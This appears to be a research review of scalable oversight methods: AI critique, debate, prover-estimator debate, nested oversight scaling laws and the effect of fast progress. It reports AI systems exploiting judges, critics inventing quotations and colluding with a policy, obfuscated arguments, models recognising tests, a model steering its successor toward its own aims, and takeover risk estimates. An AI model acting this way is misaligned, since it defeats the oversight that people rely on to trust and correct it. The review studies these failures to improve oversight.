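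Even a mediocre critic can change which strategy training rewards more. In the earlier illustration, persuasion earned more than truth-seeking because raters approved 50% of persuasive mistakes, just above the 48% threshold. Suppose a critic gets raters to reject a fifth of the mistakes they would otherwise have approved, whichever strategy produced them. Truth-seeking then earns 0.678 and persuasion 0.65, so training favours truth-seeking. But if the critic's false alarms cut raters' approval of correct answers from 90% to below 76%, persuasion earns more again.

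Debate gives the critic an opponent. Training with it goes as follows.

1. A model answers a question and argues for its answer.
2. A second model, usually a copy of the first, argues that the answer is wrong.
3. The two may reply to each other for a set number of turns.
4. An evaluator, either a person or an AI judge, decides who won.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each model learns to expose the other's mistakes.

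*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that this assumes arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood.

A debate can also narrow the question until the evaluator can answer it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The model that wrote the code defends the result by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a library (a package of ready-made code), and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The evaluator now only has to check the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

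*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, recounts the theoretical case that AI assistance can keep evaluators level with the model. The original debate proposal proved that an evaluator with modest computing power could in principle settle a very large class of problems, including many that seem to need exponentially more work to solve directly. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

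Recursive reward modelling uses models trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones. Suppose raters can't judge a 10,000-line program but can judge whether a short function does what its description says. Developers first use RLHF to train a model that checks single functions. Raters use that model to help them judge a second model's checks of whole modules, and their verdicts train the second model. They then evaluate the entire program with help from both models. A person still gives the verdict at each stage, but after the first stage that person relies on models trained on earlier verdicts, so a kind of error that raters miss early on can go unnoticed at every later stage. The recent experiments described here tested critique and debate, not this method.

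### Fact-checkers with nine kinds of help

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance with fact-checking a chatbot's answers, a task raters already find difficult. They used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini that high-quality raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. The AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On its own, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual rater.

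People were still more accurate than the assistant on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The majority verdict of several raters was right on 71.3% of them, and the assistant was right on 60.5%. Having people judge those sentences and the assistant judge the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

Jain and colleagues then showed nine groups of raters different parts of the assistant's work and gave a tenth group no help. On the 280 hard sentences, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw only search results and quotations reached 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant improvement. One group saw two opposing cases, as in a one-turn debate, and did no better than the unaided group. The researchers hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides, and this group had about twice as much to read as any other,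 so its members may have ignored the help.

The quotations helped even though the assistant was worse at these sentences than the raters were. The assistant saved them the work of finding sources, so it narrowed a gap in effort, not ability. An assistant therefore doesn't have to match the policy to be useful. But this kind of help can stop making a difference as raters improve. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%, and search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard ones.

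### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the evaluators couldn't see, so they could close the information gap by quoting from it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks once evaluators can read the text themselves, and they designed an experiment in which nothing was hidden from the evaluators.

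A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also made decisions after seeing only the argument for the solution, and after seeing no argument. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

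| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate over one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |

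In the three pairings that benefited, debate lowered the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions, the kind of error a policy can exploit, by 7 to 10 percentage points. It hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions.

Debate helped when the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was without arguments, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. In the successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in more than 90% of their correct post-debate verdicts and scored within 3 points of the critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts after one-sided advice, but in only 31% after a debate.

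An ability gap is part of what makes a critic's help useful, because a judge as good as the critic has little to learn from it. This complicates the idea that evaluators must keep level with the model. But the judge must be capable enough to use the help. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post rewritten in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate improves on one-sided advice only when the judge is above a threshold of capability.

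Longer debates added almost nothing. Verdicts after the opening statements matched verdicts after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit without the later rounds. The conditions for success are a well-supported guess, because only five pairings were tested. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train any policy on the verdicts, so their results don't show whether the improvement would last against a policy that was learning to defeat it.

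### People and AI judges with false beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 human evaluators across five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements, in three turns of up to 100 words a side. In each experiment, about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

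Of 92 people who read a debate, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement beforehand and 53 (57.61%) afterwards. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Only the debate group's change was statistically significant. But that group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups finished only about nine points apart.

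The benefit didn't reliably extend to related claims. People's accuracy on a different claim about the same topic was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% after, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit "appeared to transfer" because this final score was close to the one for claims that people had seen debated. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher, which is too wide to support the conclusion.

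The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew the facts already, which left little room to improve. Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to start from a given belief, which was false in half the cases. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.25% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.79% to 60.86%, but made no significant difference to the other three large models. So a developer who has tested debate on people can't assume it will work with an AI judge, or that a result for one AI judge will hold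 for another.

### Training against a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on the outcome of debates. When the policy trained alone against a frozen judge, it learned to exploit the judge. In the debate setup, it also trained as the critic of its own solutions. If the judge gave a solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge stayed good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and the policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without the critic and that figure.

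Debate also made up for some of a judge's weakness. With the weakened judge described earlier, accuracy held up best when the policy could reply to the critic. This supports the defenders fairly directly, because the judge hadn't improved.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a limit on length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Kenton and colleagues believe that players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made solutions more accurate while the critic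 won with spurious objections.

Another of their tests shows why better assistants may not lead to better verdicts. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A critic can recognise a mistake and still fail to convince a stubborn or erratic judge of it. If this remains true of stronger models, verdicts will improve less than the assistant does.

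### Raters who trust the assistant too much

In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, the highest figure for any group. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, which roughly cancelled out the gains from correct verdicts.

The defenders can answer that developers should show evaluators the assistant's evidence without its verdict. Showing only quotations and search results raised accuracy when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. This answer is good when a quotation can settle the question, but less convincing in economics or medicine, where much depends on which evidence the assistant selects. An assistant trained on raters' approval could learn to choose evidence that persuades them.

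Raters can over-trust an assistant without a sudden jump in AI capability. In this experiment, the assistant was no more accurate than the people who trusted it. But the pace of change affects the remedy. Practised raters who saw the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate overall than raters with no help. Jain and colleagues call the right kind of assistance a "moving target", which means developers must keep testing it as raters and models change.

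### Assistants that share the policy's errors

An assistant is unlikely to point out a mistake that it would make itself. Suppose the rater and the assistant each miss half of the policy's mistakes. If they miss them independently, a quarter of the mistakes go unnoticed, but if they miss the same ones, half do. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect AI systems' mistakes to overlap a lot because the systems share weights, data and training methods. They are writing about AI that does safety research, but the same reasoning applies to AI that assists raters.

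The usual answer is to use different kinds of evaluators. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate before giving their final answers. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from three companies, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also gave the judges different personas, which may explain some of the change. Diversity also has limits, since Zhou's panel of three model families, described earlier, still accepted more than half of a policy's wrong answers.

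A separate worry is that a critic that is a copy of the policy might collude with it, leaving a flaw unmentioned so that the policy succeeds. In a debate, the critic loses reward by doing this, so training should discourage it, provided the critic sometimes tries pointing out the flaw. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of collusion by instructing the policy to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training overrode the policy's instruction, and the policy's accuracy peaked at about the usual level, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse. Models that had learned to work together against their overseers would be a much harder test. Critique and recursive reward modelling offer less protection than debate, unless developers also reward the assistant for finding the policy's flaws.

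Models with shared training can make the same errors at any level of ability. To collude, models must be able to coordinate without being caught, but they could acquire that ability gradually.

### Flaws that no debater can find

In the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. Barnes and Christiano saw how easily this happens when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant and would be true about half the time if the main answer were wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process many times. The resulting argument almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater doesn't know which one.

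Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is hard to factor, though a quick test proves that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which one to attack without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, because the honest debater can explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

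The difficulty comes from long arguments in which every step matters. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a rater who checks ten steps at random will find it 1% of the time. Otherwise, the argument looks just like a sound one of the same length, so the rater must either accept flawed arguments or reject sound ones along with them. Writing out every step for inspection is often impossible too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short even when the version a person could check is too long to produce.

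Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to get round this.

1. The prover breaks its claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that sub-claim and continues until a person can judge what remains.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If the prover hides an error where neither model can find it, the estimator can give the sub-claims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably identify any of those probabilities as unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power.

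The tradeoff is that the method rejects some true claims. The prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities assigned to its sub-claims. If a conclusion requires all of 100 independent sub-claims to be true and the estimator rates each at 99%, the conclusion has only about a 37% chance of being true, so slight doubts are enough to defeat the argument. If the conclusion required only 60 of the 100, the same doubts would make practically no difference. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. The result is still theoretical, since it shows that good strategies exist but not that training will find them.

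The problem of obfuscated arguments depends on a gap between what a debater knows and what it can prove in steps that a person can follow. It doesn't require a jump in AI capability, since people produced such arguments without any AI. The gap will probably widen, quickly or slowly, as models acquire more knowledge that people lack.

### Human errors that honest help leaves in place

Even an honest assistant with no blind spots has to persuade a person. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. Assistance can help most with attention and expertise, and much less when raters disagree about what a good answer is, because no quotation or counterexample will settle that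 disagreement.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic mistakes. Their historical example is the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. If the leading physicists of 1880 had judged a debate about the aether, they would probably have rewarded the side arguing that it existed.

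They also doubt that debate or recursive reward modelling can yet handle pieces of evidence that share a hidden weakness. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a certain danger. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Each test report may be accurate, so a critic who examines them one at a time will find nothing to object to.

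The human debates partly answer this objection, because people did change their minds, far more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But these were beliefs about unfamiliar subjects, which people can give up easily. Participants who were less confident at the start improved slightly more, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. A belief that raters all hold firmly may be much harder to shift. The objection requires only that raters share such a bias, not that AI capability jump suddenly.

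### An assistant one generation behind

A jump creates an added problem when the assistant is an older model. Developers may prefer the previous generation because they have had time to study it, but while it might still follow most of what the new policy does after a small improvement, it might follow very little after a jump. A copy of the new policy would be equally capable however large the jump, but it would share the policy's blind spots, and nobody would have had time to learn how far to trust it.

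Even without a jump in capability, a fixed assistant may fall behind the model during training. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't train alongside the model worked no better than having no critic, and some worked worse. Training them together solves that problem, but the critic may then learn to fool the evaluator.

Developers can find such tricks and correct them, as Kenton and colleagues did with their word limit. But Kenton and colleagues could see that the critic was misleading the judge because they knew the correct answers. Jain and colleagues also needed correct labels to discover which kind of help misled raters. A jump would leave less time for this work. Jain and colleagues expect it to become harder even without a jump, because expert answers will be harder to get as AI improves.

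## What the speed of progress changes

Progress can be fast because the next model is much more capable than the last one, or because it arrives soon after it. Suppose a company could make the same total gain either in ten small steps a week apart or in one large step after ten weeks. Only the large step is strictly a capability jump, but human raters could hardly adapt to either. The size of the step matters more for AI assistants that help the raters. A large step leaves an assistant built from the previous model, which developers have had time to study, further behind the new model.

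### What a jump adds

Some failures take much longer to notice than others. OpenAI saw within days that its flattering GPT-4o update had gone wrong. The missing passages in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues were found about two years after the paper was published. A company that replaces its model every six months would catch the first kind of fault before releasing the next one, but it would find the second kind only after training several more models in the same faulty way. If it released a new model every week, it would have very little time to fix even the first kind.

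A jump can also leave raters looking for the wrong mistakes. Suppose raters catch 90% of invented references but only 30% of real references that don't support the claim. If invented references make up 90% of the current model's mistakes and unsupportive ones make up the rest, raters catch 84% of its mistakes overall. For a slightly better model, invented references might make up 70% of mistakes, and raters would catch 72% overall. After a jump, they might make up only 10%, and raters would catch 36% overall.

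These numbers are hypothetical, but the drop is no larger than the one Zhou and colleagues measured when a judge switched from a weak model's wrong answers to a strong model's. With gradual change, developers have a chance to notice the new kind of mistake while it is still uncommon and teach raters about it. But if nobody looks up the references, the raters' catch rate will still fall to 36%, only later.

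How much a jump costs developers who rely on an older assistant depends on how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseer falls behind.

### A chain of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to quantify this. They study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. They treat each step as a game that the overseer wins by catching the other model or by reaching the right verdict. They had various language models play both roles in four games, and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the model being overseen.

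The researchers then compared these ratings with general ability. In their framework, being slightly smarter doesn't make a model better at a task if the model is below some minimum ability. For example, a toddler who is bright for their age still loses every game of chess. Above the minimum, skill at the task rises in a straight line with general ability until it reaches a maximum. The slope is the number of points of task skill gained for each point of general ability.

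The slopes connect this framework to the two accounts of exploitation in the earlier section on judges. If overseers and the models they oversee have equal slopes, success depends on the gap in ability between them. If only the overseer's line rises, success depends on the overseer's own ability, as the judge account predicts.

Take the case in which both slopes are 1. Divide the total gap in general ability into n equal steps, and let the overseer's advantage be its lead on the task over an opponent of the same general ability. The chance of success at each step is then

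1 / (1 + 10^((total gap / n − advantage) / 400))

All n steps have to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is this number raised to the power n. The results for a total gap of 400 points are as follows.

| Number of steps | No advantage for the overseer | 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Two | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| Four | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Without an advantage, an overseer that tries to cover the whole distance in one step is 400 points behind and wins about 9% of the time. If the distance is split into two steps, each overseer is only 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. But both have to win, and the chance of that is 24% of 24%, or less than 6%, so the chain is less likely to succeed than the single overseer.

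If the task favours the overseer by 400 points, the overseer and its opponent are evenly matched in a single step. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds more often than a single step. With four steps, each overseer wins 85% of the time, but the extra handovers make the chain succeed less often than with two. Small steps therefore help only where the task favours the overseer, and even there developers can take too many.

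In this framework, a jump forces developers to cover the whole gap in a single step. Over 400 points, this only lowers the chance of success from 57.7% to 50%. The loss is much greater over longer distances. If the gap is 1,200 points and the overseer has the same 400-point advantage, one step succeeds about 1% of the time, while six steps succeed about 19% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage, a jump does no extra harm, because one step was already the best choice and almost certain to fail. So defenders of gradual progress need both small steps and tasks on which catching a mistake is easier than hiding one.

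Debate gave the best results of the four games. General ability made judges better but hardly changed how well debaters did, which is encouraging for oversight. Engels and colleagues estimate that nested oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time over a 400-point gap, though a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimates for the other games are much lower, but they aren't directly comparable because a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins. In all four games, the estimated chance of success generally falls as the gap widens.

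Nobody has run such a chain. The researchers tested single steps and calculated the rest, assuming that the steps are independent and that the fitted lines continue beyond the models they tested. In practice, a mistake at one step could make the next more likely, or a later overseer could correct it. The researchers also instructed the overseen models to misbehave, whereas RLHF might produce subtler tricks.

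Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from visitors' votes. A model that has learned to please people may therefore look more capable than it is, a weakness that matters particularly for an argument about fooling human raters. Engels and colleagues accept that the ratings are imperfect and suspect that some irregularities in their results reflect human preferences rather than intelligence.

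They also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the whole process at regular intervals and a single failure means losing control for good. If each round has a 10% chance of failing, the developers will more likely than not have lost control after seven rounds. That takes seven years if the rounds are yearly, but only seven months if they are monthly.

### What more time can buy

The calculation leaves out the main thing that defenders of gradual progress are counting on, which is that developers can notice a failed step, repair the training and try again. In a simple extension that includes this, developers attempt the single 400-point step, which succeeds 9.1% of the time. They notice some share of their failures and try again after each one, with the same chance of success. If they don't notice a failure, they stop there and the failed system goes into use.

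| Failures that developers notice | One attempt | Up to two | Up to five | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Half | 9.1% | 13.2% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Nine in ten | 9.1% | 16.5% | 31.7% | 50.0% |

Slower progress gives developers more attempts, which moves them to the right along a row. If they notice nine failures in ten, this helps a great deal, and a jump that allows only one attempt keeps them from most of what they could have achieved. If they notice half, five attempts get them nearly everything that unlimited time would. If they notice none, extra time makes no difference.

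With unlimited attempts, noticing nine in ten failures multiplies the odds of success by ten, as a 400-point advantage does. It therefore also makes small steps worthwhile, raising the chance of success with two 200-point steps from 5.8% to 57.7%. Good detection can replace a task that favours the overseer, but only if developers have time to act on what they find.

The extension assumes that developers notice the same share of failures every time, which favors the defenders in this respect. Wentworth argued that RLHF hides the problems that developers would need to see. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that after training, the mistakes of AI agents that do safety research will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the share of failures that people notice could fall from one round to the next.

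Suppose AI capability stopped rising tomorrow, and a company kept retraining the same medical chatbot every month with raters who never open the references. After ten years, none of the 120 rounds of training would have taught the chatbot to cite studies that support its claims, and it might well have got better at choosing references that look right. Slower progress helps only if the company uses the time to get somebody to read the studies.

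Faster AI progress can also speed up correction. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents outperformed the best of these after an average of 6.4 hours.

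That comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 methods. Even so, a company with such agents could fit many rounds of correction into a week, which weakens the claim that fast progress necessarily leaves time for too few. But all ten failures already had several benchmarks, so the agents could see whether a method had worked. When they had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. Such agents let developers try more fixes, but they don't reveal failures that nobody has thought to measure.

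### How much time there may be

Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, two of the researchers who introduced modern RLHF in 2017, have recently given different accounts of how much time is left. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, gave his in a November 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

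Patel adds in a summary of the interview that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton also described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid" in Toronto that month.

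A few generations of models could last several years or only several months. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano's main worry about the near term is that AI increasingly does the work of developing AI, which could make progress much faster. Better graders might then keep working for as many generations of models as he expects and still give people very little time. He saw "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

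In one of his Toronto lectures, covered by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. This is a striking forecast from someone whose 2018 essay argued for gradual takeoff, but it doesn't quite contradict the essay, which predicted a continuous acceleration. Capability could rise continuously over those months and still leave human raters no time to adapt.

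Christiano also told Patel that developers' methods for assessing risk are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. In Toronto he said that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Either problem would move developers up the table, towards the row where they notice none of their failures. Faster progress moves them to the left. He wants companies to slow down now, while they build the means to slow down later.

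These probabilities are one expert's judgment rather than the output of a model that others could check. Most of what he fears goes well beyond fooled raters. For instance, he worries that powerful systems could be stolen, which would make it hard for a company to hold back even if it saw the danger.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was less worried about existing models a year earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he called most of them "pretty well aligned". He thought developers had not really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. He thought people could still understand what a model had done by reading the record, and needed AI help only because the records were long. In this report's terms, he saw an effort gap but not yet an ability gap.

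Hubinger worries about losing ground truth. As long as a person can look at a record and see that something is wrong, developers can fix it and check again. Once the problems are too subtle for that, developers can no longer tell whether a fix has worked. He hopes AI researchers will do much of the work of solving this, but warns that they may need some time, which developers caught in a race may not have.

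A commenter on the essay argued that a trustworthy model can help align the next one, which will be only slightly smarter, and so on. The commenter added that progress has been smooth and that people can learn from each failure, as engineers learn from a fallen bridge. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and that it had a reasonable chance of working. But he described progress as a smooth exponential, in which the gap between each model and the next keeps growing.

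Whether the gaps widen depends on the units. If the length of task that models can complete doubles with every generation, the increase in hours grows each time, but the ratio stays the same. For oversight, the useful measure would be how often the older model catches the newer one's mistakes. On an Elo scale, equal differences in rating give equal chances of winning, so an exponential rise in hours doesn't by itself show that each handover gets harder. Hubinger's conclusion may still be right, but it needs evidence about oversight rather than task length.

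His other reply doesn't depend on units. Even an untrustworthy model that is too weak to seize power could make its successor serve the older model's aims, if developers use it to design that successor. Nothing dramatic would happen at that step, and every later model would inherit the fault. A link in the chain could fail this way without anyone noticing, however small the steps are.

Hubinger proposes two ways to make more failures visible. One is to inspect a model's internal workings, since a more capable model may get better at behaving well under observation without getting better at hiding its reasoning. The other is to deliberately build models with known faults so that developers can practise finding them. Both are sensible, but the probe that Wen and colleagues tested worked only on the model with a deliberate fault, so a method that finds deliberate faults may miss unintended ones.

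Leike, also at Anthropic, is more optimistic that evaluation can keep up. In early 2026 he argued in *Alignment is not solved* that the path to an AI able to do alignment research looks continuous, which lets developers improve their safeguards along with their models. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly over about six months of 2025. Some targeted training data also nearly eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour, in which models acting as agents turn against the people they work for.

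An AI judge produces those scores, so they could share the weaknesses of the judges discussed in earlier sections. Leike calls the method very imperfect, though he says its results are consistent with other tests and users' impressions. He also checked whether models were behaving well only because they had recognised a test. His team found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the finished model was less aware of being tested and better behaved. He concludes that this awareness has some effect, but a much smaller one than the real improvement.

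Under Leike's plan, people only have to build an AI that they can trust and that is about as good as they are at alignment research, then let it work on the harder problem of overseeing a superintelligence. He expects people to be able to check the AI's work because it is in their own field. If he is right, the last handover from people to AI happens while the ability gap is still close to zero.

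But people can lack the time to check work they could understand. Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than anyone could have checked by rerunning them, so the researchers had each agent describe its method in a short paper and used another AI to compare the paper with the code. This is reasonable when a benchmark can measure whether the method worked, but it gives much less assurance for research that calls for judgment, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe.

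Leike accepts that this part is unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards of success and made little progress, and he doesn't know why. He thinks developers may be able to work around the difficulty by having AI try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. He also says automated research might speed up progress so much that people would have little time to learn how to align a superintelligence.
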